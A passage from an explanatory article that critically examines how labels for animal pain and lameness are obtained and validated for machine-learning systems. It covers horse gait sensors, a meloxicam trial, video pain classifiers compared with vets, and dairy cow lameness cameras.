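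The foal measurements suggest that some asymmetry is inborn, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Foals trot irregularly, and many varied so much from stride to stride that their averages meant little. Excluding the most variable foals would have left only 8 Standardbreds and 22 Warmbloods. A vet had examined the foals, but nobody X-rayed them, so some may have had osteochondrosis, a developmental joint disease common in both breeds. The disease probably doesn't explain all the asymmetry, because 83% of the Standardbred foals were asymmetric, while only about half of Standardbreds had signs of the disease in a Norwegian study the paper cites.

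We can't tell from these surveys how often the thresholds give a false alarm, because nobody knows how many of the horses were in pain. In the survey of 222 owner-sound horses, 72.5% were above the threshold, which is consistent with a specificity of either 34% or 100%. If 20 in every 100 horses were in pain and all 20 were above the threshold, then 52.5 of the other 80 were false alarms, and specificity was 34%. If every horse above the threshold was in pain, specificity was 100%.

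### A painkiller that made no difference

Persson-Sjodin and colleagues tested whether measured asymmetry reflects pain by giving horses meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. They recruited 66 riding horses whose asymmetry exceeded the thresholds but whose owners considered them sound. Each horse received meloxicam for four days and a placebo of vanilla yoghurt for another four, in random order and about two weeks apart. The owners and riders did not know which treatment the horse was getting. Blood tests confirmed that the drug had reached a level that had reduced lameness in earlier research. If inflammation was causing the asymmetry, the horses should have moved more evenly on meloxicam than on the placebo.

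The researchers measured each horse's largest asymmetry in a straight line and on a circle, on hard and soft ground, and found that the drug had no significant effect in any of the four comparisons. It also had no significant effect on either surface among the most uneven 30% of horses, which seemed most likely to be in pain. The p-values for these six results ranged from 0.31 to 0.75. If the drug did nothing, a result at least as strong as the one with the lowest p-value would still occur in about three out of ten such comparisons.

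The trial was well designed, and hope doesn't bias sensor readings as it can an owner's judgment. But a group average can hide a minority of horses that did respond. If one horse in five was in pain, and the drug reduced the unevenness of its pelvis by 3 mm, the average would fall by only 0.6 mm. A horse's pelvis readings typically changed by about 1.5 mm between measurements anyway. Looking at the most uneven horses was a sensible way around this, but there were only 17 on each surface.

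### What could explain the result

The horses may move unevenly because they naturally favour one side, as people favour one hand, or because their legs differ slightly in shape. The foals fit this explanation, as do the horses that win at a high level despite moving unevenly. However, competing successfully does not rule out pain, and Zetterberg and colleagues point out that treating a hidden problem might make even these horses perform better.

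Alternatively, the horses may have been in pain that meloxicam did not relieve. Persson-Sjodin and colleagues cite experiments in which meloxicam reduced lameness from an inflamed joint but not lameness from pressure on the sole of the hoof. Judged by their response to meloxicam alone, the horses with sole pressure would have seemed free of pain. Long-standing pain may also be hard to relieve with one drug. In an earlier trial in horses that had been lame for at least four months, the anti-inflammatory phenylbutazone alone had no measurable effect on the group's asymmetry, but combining it with a second drug, flunixin, reduced it.

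The thresholds may also be too low. They are designed to rule out measurement error, so they will flag many horses with small, steady and harmless asymmetries. Higher thresholds would flag fewer of these horses, but a third of the elite horses would still exceed double the current level, and the most asymmetric horses in the meloxicam trial responded no better than the rest. Higher thresholds would also miss more horses with mild lameness, which are the ones vets most need help with.

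These explanations lead to different predictions. If a horse is naturally uneven, its asymmetry should change little when a vet numbs its legs or gives it stronger painkillers, and should stay roughly the same through years of work. If it has pain that meloxicam does not relieve, the asymmetry should shrink when a vet numbs the painful area, and some of these horses should later become obviously lame. If the threshold is too low, horses just above it should do no worse than those just below, while those far above it should respond to treatment or go lame more often. Testing these predictions would require following horses whose owners consider them sound for years and examining them with nerve blocks and scans. Zetterberg and colleagues were still calling for such studies in 2024.

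More than one explanation is probably true, since the 66 horses may be uneven for different reasons. A model trained to predict "asymmetric" would learn from a single label that covers both horses in pain and healthy horses, and more accurate sensors would not separate them.

### When the software and the vet disagree

Other developers go back to vets for their labels and use the sensors only as input. The program in *Discrimination of the Lame Limb in Horses Using a Machine Learning Method* works this way. It combines 27 measurements, most of them from EQUISYM, a French system with seven sensors, and it matched the specialists' labels for 86% of horses. The results for each group were very uneven:

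| Vets' label | Horses | Program agreed | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right front lame | 92 | 93.5% | Sound (4 horses) |
| Left front lame | 89 | 91.0% | Sound (6) |
| Left hind lame | 36 | 91.7% | A front leg (3) |
| Right hind lame | 39 | 76.9% | A front leg (9) |
| Sound | 31 | 54.8% | A front leg (12) |

The overall figure looks good because 256 of the 287 horses were lame. The program called only 10 of them sound, a sensitivity of 96% for lameness in any leg, but it also called 14 of the 31 sound horses lame. In a yard of 100 horses with 10 lame, it would flag nearly all 10 along with about 41 of the other 90, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. That would be a serious problem if such alerts were built into riding equipment, which is the eventual aim.

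Even these figures may be optimistic. Because there were so few sound and hind-lame horses, the researchers set no horses aside for testing. They trained the program on all 287 and estimated its accuracy by repeatedly resampling the same animals.

All 14 disputed horses count as the program's errors because the vets are the reference standard, but the program may have been right about some of them. Each horse's owner did think it fit for its work, and three specialists saw nothing wrong with it on film. That is better evidence than the single opinion behind each "lame" label, but the specialists judged by eye and may have missed some mild lameness that the sensors picked up.

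Two recent comparisons of phone apps with vets could not establish which was right when they disagreed. De Chiara, Montano and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between subjective gait assessment and markerless video gait-analysis in endurance horses*, filmed 110 horses at long-distance races while an official vet judged whether they were moving well enough to compete. Over 188 examinations, agreement between the vet and the app was low (kappa 0.26). Kappa was 0.75 for severe asymmetry, 0.25 for no asymmetry and 0.13 for mild asymmetry, and the agreement on mild asymmetry was not reliably better than chance. The app may have been flagging harmless unevenness or the vet may have been missing lameness, but there is no way to tell with only one vet and no further examination of the horses. The researchers also filmed without a tripod and from a different position than the vet's, which may have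 added to the disagreement.

The result in *Agreement between subjective evaluations and a markerless AI-based gait analysis system* (Meistro, Ralletti and colleagues, 2025) is easier to interpret because the study used two vets. Both had more than ten years of experience, and they independently graded 24 Italian racehorses trotting on a circle while Sleip recorded them.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
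| One vet with the other | −0.20 to 0.36 |
| Vets with Sleip | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| Each vet with their own grades, from video four months later | about 0.22 |
| Sleip with itself, ten days later (10 horses) | 0.43 |

The app agreed with the vets about as well as the vets agreed with each other, or slightly better, but the vets agreed so little that this is a very easy test of expert equivalence to pass. The scoring was also lenient. For each run, the researchers compared the vet's and the app's grades for the worst leg, whichever leg that was, so a vet who saw mild lameness in the left front and an app that measured mild asymmetry in the right hind would count as agreeing. Sleip's consistency was only moderate, though some of the horses may really have changed over the ten days.

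Which side should be the reference depends on the question. The phone is the better reference for how far the pelvis dropped, because researchers have checked it against cameras, but neither side is good enough for judging whether the horse hurts. Researchers are already starting to use the apps as the reference. Jonkhart, Serra Bragança and colleagues (2025) needed normal horses for the experiment in *The effect of full‐limb flexion tests on static and dynamic muscle activity*, so they used Sleip to screen horses whose owners considered them sound and rejected any that it rated mildly asymmetric or worse. This was a reasonable way to get an even group, and the study wasn't about pain. But if many researchers define normal horses this way, an app later tested on those horses will look better at recognising normal horses than it is.

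### Numbing the leg as a test

Diagnostic anaesthesia is a more specific test than meloxicam because it numbs one part of one leg, while meloxicam acts on the whole horse. If a horse's head nod shrinks by 12 mm soon after a vet numbs its left front foot, and an earlier injection elsewhere made no difference, natural crookedness is unlikely to explain the nod. Measuring the change with sensors also involves much less guesswork than judging it by eye.

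In *Changes in Head and Pelvic Movement Symmetry after Diagnostic Anaesthesia*, Pfau, Clark and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 607 diagnostic blocks in 179 horses at a British referral hospital. Head asymmetry fell by an average of 7 to 19 mm, depending on the measure, after front-leg blocks that the vets judged successful, and rose by 1 to 2 mm after those they judged unsuccessful. Pelvic asymmetry fell by about 3 to 7 mm after successful hind-leg blocks and changed by less than 1 mm after unsuccessful ones. Leg pain can therefore cause the kind of asymmetry that the sensors measure, and relieving the pain can reduce it.

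The result does not show that an uneven horse is in pain. These were lame patients that vets had already chosen to investigate, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the uneven horses in an ordinary stable would respond to a block. The vets could also see the sensor readings before recording a verdict, though only after about 30 seconds, a weakness shared with the earlier study by Pfau, Bolt and colleagues. For hind legs, vets and sensors agreed only loosely, since blocks that the vets called partly successful reduced asymmetry about as much as those they called fully successful. Most of the average changes were smaller than the variation between repeated measurements in horses that are not lame, so a small improvement in one horse proves little.

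Results from nerve blocks also suggest the opposite problem, that a horse can be in pain but move evenly. A horse that is equally sore in both front legs, for example, may take shorter steps. In *Application of the Ridden Horse Pain Ethogram to 150 Horses*, Dyson and Pollard (2023) studied horses that performed poorly under a rider. They scored each horse on 24 behaviours, such as holding the ears back or tilting the head, and a score of 8 or more suggests pain. In 52 of the horses they could see no left-right difference, only short steps or weak hind legs. After nerve blocks, and in some cases a change of saddle, the median score for the whole group fell from 9 to 2. The score before treatment was almost unrelated to how lame the horse looked.

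If that is right, an app that measures only asymmetry would miss many horses that are in pain. But the evidence has large gaps. Dyson, who helped to develop the list, scored every horse and knew which had received blocks. No horse received a placebo injection. The team also changed the saddles of 56 horses, which may account for some of the improvement. And the team judged "no left-right difference" by eye, when a sensor might have detected one.

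A better experiment would take horses that their owners consider sound but whose asymmetry is above the threshold, and inject either anaesthetic or salt water without the vet or the rider knowing which. Sensors would measure each horse before and after, and nobody judging the result would see the readings. If the anaesthetic evened out the gait of many more horses than the salt water did, the owners would have been missing pain. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the vet might have numbed the wrong place, the horse might be sore in several places, and a stiff joint can make a horse's gait uneven without hurting.

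### Owners as witnesses

Almost all research on "sound" horses relies on owners to judge soundness. Owners have an advantage over vets because they see the horse every day and often feel it move beneath them. But Persson-Sjodin and colleagues cite two studies of horses in regular work in which vets judged 53% of 57 horses and 38% of 506 to be lame. Vets are fallible too, as their poor agreement with one another shows, but "owner-sound" can't be taken to mean free of pain.

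Zetterberg and colleagues asked the riders of 71 of the elite horses in their study whether the horse had a better and a worse side, and the riders of 65 said yes. Their answers were unrelated to the asymmetry that the sensors measured in a straight line. On a circle, horses that riders called one-sided were somewhat more uneven, but answers to more specific questions, such as whether the horse leaned on one rein, did not match the measurements. Riders may feel something real that head and pelvis sensors don't capture, or they may be repeating the common belief that every horse has a stiff side.

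Owners are even less reliable when they hope for an improvement. Conzemius and Evans (2012), in *Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis*, studied lame dogs that had received a placebo in a drug trial. They compared owners' and vets' opinions with readings from a force plate, which measures how hard each leg presses on the ground. Both owners and the vets who examined the dogs often reported improvement when the force plate showed none. The expectation probably came from the people, since the dogs could not have known they were supposed to be getting better.

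A force plate does not measure pain either. A dog may feel better without putting more weight on a bad leg, and arthritis has good and bad weeks, so some of those owners may have been right. But in a trial without a placebo group, all of these reports would have counted as evidence that the drug worked. An AI trained on owners' judgments of improvement after treatment would have the same problem, because those judgments reflect the owners' hopes as well as the animals' recovery.

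## Horse pain read from video: training on induced pain and testing on subtle pain

A horse can be in pain without limping, so some developers study its face and posture instead of its gait. *Towards Machine Recognition of Facial Expressions of Pain in Horses* describes two ways to build a program that recognizes pain. Developers can have it measure details such as ear position and then apply a rule about which combinations suggest pain. Or they can train it on raw video so that it learns the signs from the video, but this requires many films of horses already known to be in pain or not. Nobody knows for certain whether a sick horse is in pain, so the closest substitute is film of healthy horses to which researchers have briefly caused pain.

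### What a known stimulus buys, and what it costs

With the blood-pressure cuff or chilli extract described earlier, every clip filmed while the stimulus is working is labelled "pain", and every clip filmed without it is labelled "no pain". As with the videos of induced lameness, a rater's mistake can't affect the label. Each horse also appears in both conditions, so a horse that naturally carries its ears low will do so with and without the cuff.

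Broomé, Gleerup and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics are Important for the Recognition of Equine Pain in Video*, trained a neural network on films of horses in induced pain and reported that it did better than veterinary experts. But the induced pain was unlike most of the pain vets treat. Human volunteers who undergo the same procedures rate the pain at 4 or 5 out of 10, and it ends within half an hour. A horse with a diseased joint may hurt on and off for months, and it has time to learn to take weight off the leg.

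There are also very few such films. The 2019 network was trained on video of six horses. In *Sharing Pain*, Broomé, Ask and colleagues (2022) point out that the large networks used for human video are trained on about 450 hours of footage, more than 40 times as much as the researchers had, and that it would be unethical to film that many horses in pain.

Researchers who know the stimulus also can't be sure how much pain it causes. *Sharing Pain* used horses that had been injected with bacterial toxin in the hock, the large joint of the hind leg. The toxin inflames the joint for about a day, but the severity depends on the horse's immune system and history, so the same dose hurts some horses more than others. One of the eight injected horses never scored above zero for pain afterwards. It may have felt nothing, or it may have hidden the pain. The researchers understandably left it out, but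 if it was hiding pain, it was the kind of horse a detector should help.

*Equine Pain Behavior Classification via Self-Supervised Disentangled Pose Representation* (2021) warns that a model may learn to recognise the recording session instead of the pain. If the films of horses in pain come from the afternoon and the films of pain-free horses from the morning, the model can tell them apart by the light alone.

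### Six horses in clear pain and seven in subtle pain

Broomé and colleagues asked whether a model trained on clear, brief pain could recognise the milder pain of an inflamed joint. They had two sets of films:

| | Clear pain | Subtle pain |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 6 | 7 |
| Cause | Cuff or chilli extract | Toxin injected into the hock |
| Videos | 60 | 90 |
| Total length | 9 h 45 min | 8 h 41 min |
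| Source of the label | Whether the stimulus was on | Average score from three raters |

The researchers induced pain in both sets, but they used the stimulus to label only the clear set. For the subtle set, three people independently scored each horse on a scale from 0 to 39 that combines several signs of orthopaedic pain. The highest score anyone gave was 10. After the injection, any average above zero counted as "pain", so a single point from one rater, an average of 0.33, was enough to label a whole video.

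The raters also scored the horse in its stall, just before or after it was filmed outside the stall, rather than scoring the video. The researchers then cut each video, usually several minutes long, into five-second clips and gave every clip the video's label. That works for the clear set, because a horse with a tight cuff shows signs of pain almost continuously, but a horse with a mildly sore joint shows them in bursts. If the signs appeared in only a third of the clips, a model that detected every burst and nothing else would miss two-thirds of the clips labelled "pain".

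### Clean labels for the wrong pain

The team tried two networks. They trained the smaller one, with 1.5 million parameters, only on horse films. The larger one, with 25 million, had already been trained to recognise human activities such as playing the trumpet, and the team retrained only its last layer. Both networks took in each video frame and a map of the motion in it. In tests within one dataset, the team tested the networks on a horse that was not in the training films.

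The score was F1, which combines precision (how many of the clips that the model called painful had that label) and recall, another name for sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The researchers calculated the score separately for "pain" and "no pain" and averaged the two, so that a model could not do well by always giving the same answer. Random guessing gives a score of about 50%.

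| Trained on | Tested on | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pain | Clear pain | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Subtle pain | Subtle pain | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Both | Subtle pain | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| Clear pain only | Subtle pain | 56.3% | 52.6% |
| Clear pain, then fine-tuned on subtle pain | Subtle pain | 54.0% | 51.8% |

The networks learned almost nothing about subtle pain from training on the subtle films. The small network did best when those films were left out of its training, averaging 56.3% over three training runs, with 58.2% for the best run. Accurate labels for induced pain were more useful than poor labels for subtle pain. Researchers hope for similar transfer when they train language models on easy problems and test them on hard ones.

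Fine-tuning the network's last layer on the subtle films lowered the score. The drop was four points from the best run but only about two from the average, and the runs varied by nearly three points. The subtle labels don't appear to have helped, but the drop is too small to show that they did harm.

A score of 56% is also not far above guessing. Averaged over the three runs, scores for individual horses ranged from 50% to 60%. Broomé and colleagues suggest that errors in the labels hide some of the model's ability. This is possible, since even a perfect model would score badly against labels like these, but a poor model would too, so we can't distinguish the two from this score.

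The two datasets came from different countries, four years apart, so the lighting in one stable could not have helped the model in the other. The model probably learned something about horses, but it is less clear whether it learned to recognise pain. Its most confident correct "no pain" predictions were all for horses holding their heads up, and it seemed to treat movement as a sign of comfort, so it may partly have learned to tell alert horses from dull ones.

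Higher figures for horse pain often come from easier tests. In a study by Lencioni and colleagues, a network classified photographs as "pain" or "no pain" with 88.3% accuracy. *Automated recognition of emotional states of horses from facial expressions* notes that the study did not reserve separate horses for testing, so the network may have been tested on horses it had seen in training. Although the horses were filmed before and after castration, the labels came entirely from people scoring their faces on the Horse Grimace Scale, so the 88.3% measures how often the network agreed with people who scored the same faces.

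### The model against 27 vets

Broomé and colleagues then showed 25 five-second clips from the subtle set to 27 Swedish horse vets. Thirteen clips had the label "pain" and twelve had the label "no pain". The vets scored each clip from 0 to 10, knowing that only 0 meant no pain. The best run of the small network classified the same clips.

The model classified 19 of the 25 clips correctly (10 of the 13 "pain" clips and 9 of the 12 "no pain" clips), an accuracy of 76%, compared with 51% for the vets. Its F1 score was 76.9% for pain and 75.0% for no pain, averaging 76.0%. The vets' average F1 score was 47.6%.

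Vets don't work from five seconds of silent video of an unfamiliar horse. An expert assessment usually takes about two minutes, and in practice the vet also knows the horse's history and can examine it. The researchers chose short clips because the model works on five seconds at a time, and to keep the vets from tiring. The vets and the model therefore judged the same clips, but under conditions that suited the model better.

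The vets were also reluctant to call a horse free of pain. Broomé and colleagues think this may be because vets are taught that signs of pain can be subtle. But this reluctance doesn't explain the poor result, because the vets' accuracy was still about 51% when scores of 1, or even 2, were counted as "no pain". Their scores had almost nothing to do with the labels. According to the published counts for each clip, they gave a score above zero 73% of the time when the label was "pain" and 72% of the time when it was "no pain", with average scores of 3.1 and 3.0.

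Pooling their opinions would have made matters worse. The majority of vets was right about only 11 of the 25 clips, or 44%, so much of the error was shared. The signs that vets learn to look for may be to blame. Two other experts listed the signs visible in each clip, using the Horse Grimace Scale for the face, and most were about as common in horses labelled free of pain:

| Sign | 13 "pain" clips | 12 "no pain" clips |
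|---|---|---|
| Ears turned back | 8 | 6 |
| Tension above the eye | 7 | 8 |
| Tightened eyelids | 2 | 4 |
| Strained nostrils | 7 | 6 |
| Strained mouth | 8 | 3 |

Only the strained mouth separated the two groups at all well, and with so few clips that could be luck.

The labels may be wrong instead. All 27 vets scored two of the "no pain" clips above zero, with averages of 5.5 and 5.9. Both clips showed a horse with its ears clearly back, tightened eyelids and tension above the eyes. The vets were wrong if the researchers filmed these clips before the injection, but if they filmed them afterwards, the vets may have seen a burst of pain that was absent when the raters were scoring the horse. The model called both clips painless. Changing those two labels would raise the vets' accuracy to 59% and lower the model's to 68%, shrinking the gap from 25 points to 9. Choosing only these two clips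 to relabel favours the vets, and nobody knows that the labels are wrong, but a claim to beat experts shouldn't depend so heavily on two clips.

The 76% probably overstates the model's accuracy for other reasons too. The researchers picked the best of several runs based on performance on the same dataset that supplied the clips. They also left out painful videos with an average score below 1, which made the task easier for everyone. On the full subtle-pain dataset, the same run scored 58.2%. Even if the clips were independent, 19 right out of 25 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 89%, and all 25 came from the same seven horses.

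The results show only that the model agreed with the raters' scores more often than the vets did on this set of clips. The model might be better at seeing pain in five-second clips, but the study isn't enough to establish that, and it provides very little evidence on whether the model would beat a vet examining the horse in person. Broomé and colleagues propose a more modest use, in which the software watches for hours and picks out episodes for a vet to review. People can't do that job well, and the software might be useful even with many false alarms.

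### Pain that stops when someone walks in

Horses may also show less pain when people are present. Broomé and colleagues cite Torcivia and McDonnell (2020), who found that visits from caretakers interrupted signs of discomfort in horses recovering from orthopaedic surgery. This could make a rater's label wrong, and adding more raters would not fix the error. If a horse stops shifting its weight whenever someone comes to its stall, three people standing there will all miss that behaviour.

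A label based on the stimulus avoids that mistake, because the cuff is tight whether or not the horse reacts. But a model trained only on footage of horses with people nearby will still learn what pain looks like when a horse is being watched. A person in the picture can also cause errors directly. One of the 25 clips had a person in it, and the model wrongly classified that horse as in pain, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. A map of the pixels that influenced the prediction showed that it was based partly on the person.

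*Equine Pain Behavior Classification via Self-Supervised Disentangled Pose Representation* (Rashid, Broomé and colleagues) used cameras left running in the stall to film horses from the same joint-inflammation trial. To stop the model from relying on the light or the background, the researchers first trained a network to separate the horse's pose from the rest of the picture, then judged pain from the pose alone. The model was right 60% of the time. The approach does not use the face, and Broomé and colleagues suspect that it may detect a posture the horse adopted because of earlier pain, even if the pain has since stopped.

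According to Tech4Animals' *Horses Archives*, the publications page of a research group in Haifa, a 2026 system used stall cameras to measure how long hospitalised horses spent resting, feeding and moving. It distinguished painful from non-painful states with 80% accuracy. Hours of unobserved behaviour should be much harder to fake than a facial expression. But a hospitalised horse may eat less because of illness or drugs, and the 80% figure is only as reliable as the decision about which horses were in pain.

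### Looking at the right part of the face

The score alone can't show that a model recognises pain, so some researchers check what its verdicts are based on. They usually use a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the model. In video, the hot spots move with the horse's head, so adding them up over many frames is meaningless. SHIC-XE (2026), from a team led by Marcelo Feighelstein of Tel-Hai University in Israel, projects each map onto a fixed three-dimensional horse's face. A hot spot on the left ear then always lands in the same place, so researchers can total the spots over a whole video and compare the result with the regions that experts name.

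The Jerusalem Post reports that the model relied especially on the ears and cheek muscles. Feighelstein told the newspaper that the team had "proved" the model reaches the correct conclusion and focuses on the relevant anatomy.

This kind of check is good at catching bad models, because hot spots on the wall or a bystander mean something is wrong, whatever the accuracy. A model that passes may still misinterpret what it detects. A horse turns its ears back when it is in pain but also when it is listening to something behind it, and the heat map would look the same in both cases. In Broomé and colleagues' clips, the small network's three most confident correct "pain" predictions all involved ears turned back. Its three false alarms all involved ears turned partly back, a lowered head, or both. The vets gave high scores mostly to clips with the textbook signs and still did no better than chance.

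How much the agreement shows depends on where the model's labels came from. If people produced them by scoring ears and cheeks, the model will use ears and cheeks because the raters did, and agreement with experts is no surprise. If the labels recorded only whether a cuff was tight, they didn't indicate which features mattered. If the model still used the ears, that would be evidence that ears change when the cuff goes on, although they might change because the horse is frightened.

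The heat maps are not very stable evidence either. *A segment-based framework for explainability in animal affective computing* tested classifiers on cat pain, horse pain and dog emotions, and found the eye area the most important in all three, whereas SHIC-XE points to the ears and cheeks. This may well be because different models rely on different parts of the face. But *Using deep learning models to decode emotional states in horses* applied three explanation methods to a single model, which classified horses as comfortable or not, and the methods disagreed about the same photographs. For one picture, the first highlighted the mouth and nostrils, the second the ears and the front of the face, and the third the neck. The paper considers these areas generally consistent with what experts expect, but if the mouth, ears, face and neck all count as expected, almost any heat map that highlights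 part of the horse would pass.

Researchers could test more directly whether the model uses the horses' ears by covering them in the video and seeing whether its output changes. To test whether it uses the ears to detect pain, they would have to change the pain, for example by giving some horses a painkiller and others a placebo, then checking whether the model's scores fall more after the painkiller.

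## Dairy cow lameness: several observers and no gold standard

Lameness is common in dairy cows and usually painful. Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues (2026), in *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, estimate that it affects roughly 20–30% of cows in commercial herds and, using figures more than a decade old, that each case costs $120 to $300. Vets and farm staff look for it by locomotion scoring, watching each cow walk past and grading her. The main signs, according to Islam, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision for Cattle Health and Welfare Monitoring*, are an arched back, a bobbing head, and short or uneven strides. The widely used Sprecher scale runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (severely lame). British farms use a scale from 0 to 3, on which 2 and 3 count as lame.

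Scoring several hundred cows takes a long time, so farms do it only now and then, and a cow may have been in pain for weeks before anyone notices. A camera by the milking parlour could score every cow every day. But developers train these systems on locomotion scores from human observers, who don't agree very well. Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which the average kappa between observers, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 before the observers were trained and 0.52 afterwards. They also reviewed 43 studies of automatic systems, with accuracies from 70% to 98%. Those accuracies are hard to interpret because developers seldom report how well their own observers agreed, as *Video-based Automatic Lameness Detection of Dairy Cows using Pose Estimation* (2024) points out.

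### What 82% and 87% refer to

For *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows*, Szyc, Hebda and colleagues (2025) collected 832 videos of cows walking past a camera in five Polish barns. One neural network found the cow in each frame and another marked 22 points on her body. From these points, software measured the curve of the spine, the movement of the head, and how close each hind hoof landed to the print of the front hoof on the same side. Several programs then turned the measurements into a grade from 1 to 7, equivalent to half steps from 1 to 4 on Sprecher's scale. No cow in the study scored above 4 on that scale.

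| Task | Best program | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grade out of seven | 40.8% | 45.2% |
| Within one grade | 73.6% | 79.5% |
| Healthy (1–3) or lame (6–7) | 82.1% | 87.2% |

A different program performed best in each row. The program that was most often within one grade gave the exact grade only 23.7% of the time. Choosing the best program for each task using the same videos it was scored on also makes the results look slightly better than they should.

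The 82.1% seems to be a balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The published figures give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. The program detected 69 of the 98 lame cows and wrongly flagged about 34 of the 540 healthy ones. Its ordinary accuracy would be 90%. Balanced accuracy is the fairer measure here, since a program that classified every cow as healthy would have an ordinary accuracy of 85%.

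The experts' 87.2% comes from three of them grading 45 videos, whereas the program's score covers 638. With 45 videos, chance alone could move an expert's score by about ten points in either direction, so the data can't show whether the experts were better or worse than the program.

The experts were also at a disadvantage because the program had trained on hundreds of the labels, most of which one senior vet had made or checked, and could learn that vet's habits. The 87.2% therefore measures how often three experts agreed with labels that largely reflect one colleague's judgment. The experts' kappas with one another on the seven-grade scale were only 0.23 to 0.37, counting a near miss as a full disagreement. Szyc and colleagues give the upper end of the range as 0.60, but that figure compares one expert's grades with the same expert's earlier ones. Having a single vet check the labels makes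 them more consistent, but any mistake that vet makes regularly becomes part of the reference standard.

### Leaving out the borderline cows

Szyc and colleagues left 194 of the 832 videos, nearly a quarter, out of the healthy-or-lame test because the cows in them had a grade of 4 or 5, the grades experts agree on least.

Excluding the middle grades makes the task much easier. If the test included every cow and drew the line between grades 4 and 5, an error of one grade could misclassify a healthy cow as lame. Without those grades, the program would have to mistake a 3 for a 6, an error of three grades. If it classified the 194 excluded cows at random and got half of them right, its ordinary accuracy over the whole herd would be 81% instead of 90%. The experts benefited from the same exclusion, which partly explains why they scored 87% on this task but 45% on exact grades.

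Excluding unclear cases is a reasonable way to test whether spine curvature is related to lameness, but a poor way to predict how the camera will perform on a farm, where no one knows in advance which cows a vet would find hard to grade. Some of the excluded cows were probably lame, since grade 5 corresponds to a Sprecher score of 3, which the paper describes as moderate lameness and many researchers count as clinically lame. A fairer test would let the program return "unsure" and report how often it did.

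### Agreement with vets, and damage in the hoof

CattleEye, a commercial system from Belfast, films cows from above as they leave the milking parlour. Customers want to know whether it can replace a vet in scoring lameness, and researchers at the University of Liverpool have compared it with vets twice. In *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection*, Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) had two vets score cows in two herds, in a dataset of 903 animals. The vets agreed with each other on "lame" or "not lame" 88.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. The system agreed with each vet 86.2% of the time, with kappas of 0.37 and 0.32.

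By that measure, CattleEye comes close to passing an expert equivalence test. But the two vets agreed only moderately beyond chance, even though they had trained under the same expert and worked together for over two years. The raw percentages look high largely because most of the cows were not lame. A larger study, *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system* (Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), compared 40,116 pairs of scores from 11 farms. Szyc and colleagues put the number of cows at 7,709. Agreement was again above 80%, but kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38.

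These comparisons measure whether the camera detects what vets notice. To test whether the camera or the vets detect disease, both Liverpool studies also used a different label, the lesions a vet saw when a trimmer lifted and cut the cow's hooves. The advantage of this label is that it doesn't come from watching the cow walk.

In the 2023 study, CattleEye had a sensitivity of 52% for potentially painful lesions, compared with 29% for a trained vet, and the paper concludes that the system was more sensitive. But the test covered 84 cows, and the percentages work out to 21 with such lesions, of which the system found 11 and the vet found 6. The system also raised 12 false alarms to the vet's 7, so their overall accuracy was identical. CattleEye's maker paid for the study, took part in discussions about its design and approved the final version. In the 2025 study, which had far more cows, the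 vets were slightly better than the system at both detecting lesions and avoiding false alarms.

Results also depend on which lesions count. In an earlier conference abstract, *Evaluation of a fully automated video surveillance system for cattle lameness detection*, Siachos, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues scored the same cows against two lesion definitions. In *Sensitivity and specificity of mobility scoring for the detection of foot lesions*, Logan, McAloon and colleagues (2024) did the same for human observers on 12 Irish farms. They examined all four feet of 595 randomly selected cows, rather than relying on cows already sent for treatment.

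| Study | Lesions counted | Camera: sensitivity / specificity | Human: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | Potentially painful | 52% / 81% | 29% / 89% |
| Siachos and colleagues, abstract | Severe | 40% / 88% | 53% / 83% |
| Siachos and colleagues, abstract | Moderate or severe | 23% / 92% | 29% / 87% |
| Siachos and colleagues, 2025 | Severe | 53% / 74% | 60% / 78% |
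| Logan and colleagues | Severe | – | 43% / 94% |
| Logan and colleagues | Any | – | 18% / 96% |

More than half of the Irish cows had some hoof lesion, and many of these lesions probably didn't hurt enough to change how the cow walked. The last row therefore doesn't show that observers overlook four lame cows in five. Using lesions as the reference can also miss lame cows. Islam and colleagues report that 70–90% of lameness cases involve the hoof, so if a camera correctly flagged a cow with a bad hip, that would be counted as a false alarm. Hoof lesions are visible damage to the foot, which overlaps with lameness and with pain but is not the same as either.

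A system that flags too many cows can also look better than it is when judged by sensitivity alone. *Performance of human observers* (2018) reports that a three-dimensional camera system detected 75% of lesions in the hoof's horn, more than either of two observers. But it correctly cleared only 60% of the cows without these lesions, compared with at least 80% for the observers.

The most encouraging result for CattleEye is that, in the 2025 study, cows with severe lesions already had higher average scores than cows with milder lesions 23 days before trimming. A farmer who could act on that difference would spare a cow about three weeks of worsening disease. But a difference between group averages doesn't mean that the system could identify individual cows with severe lesions that early.

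### Labels from video titles and from untrained viewers

Labels from the internet take much less work to collect. Sohan, Abdul Hafez and Alzubi (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility of Internet-Sourced Video for Automatic Cattle Lameness Detection*, collected 50 YouTube videos of cattle and labelled each one "lame" or "normal" from its title and description. They trained a network on 30 of the videos, and it classified 18 of the other 20 correctly. They acknowledge they couldn't verify the labels.

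The 90% accuracy measures how well the network predicted what uploaders had written. People who post a video titled "lame cow" have probably chosen an obvious case, so this test may leave out borderline animals, as the Polish one did deliberately. The network may also have used differences in how the videos were recorded. Based on the published totals, the lame videos averaged about 40 frames per second and the normal ones 30, which suggests different kinds of camera. The 50 videos show only 42 animals, and the paper doesn't report whether any animal appeared in both the training and test sets. With 20 test videos, a result of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of 70%.

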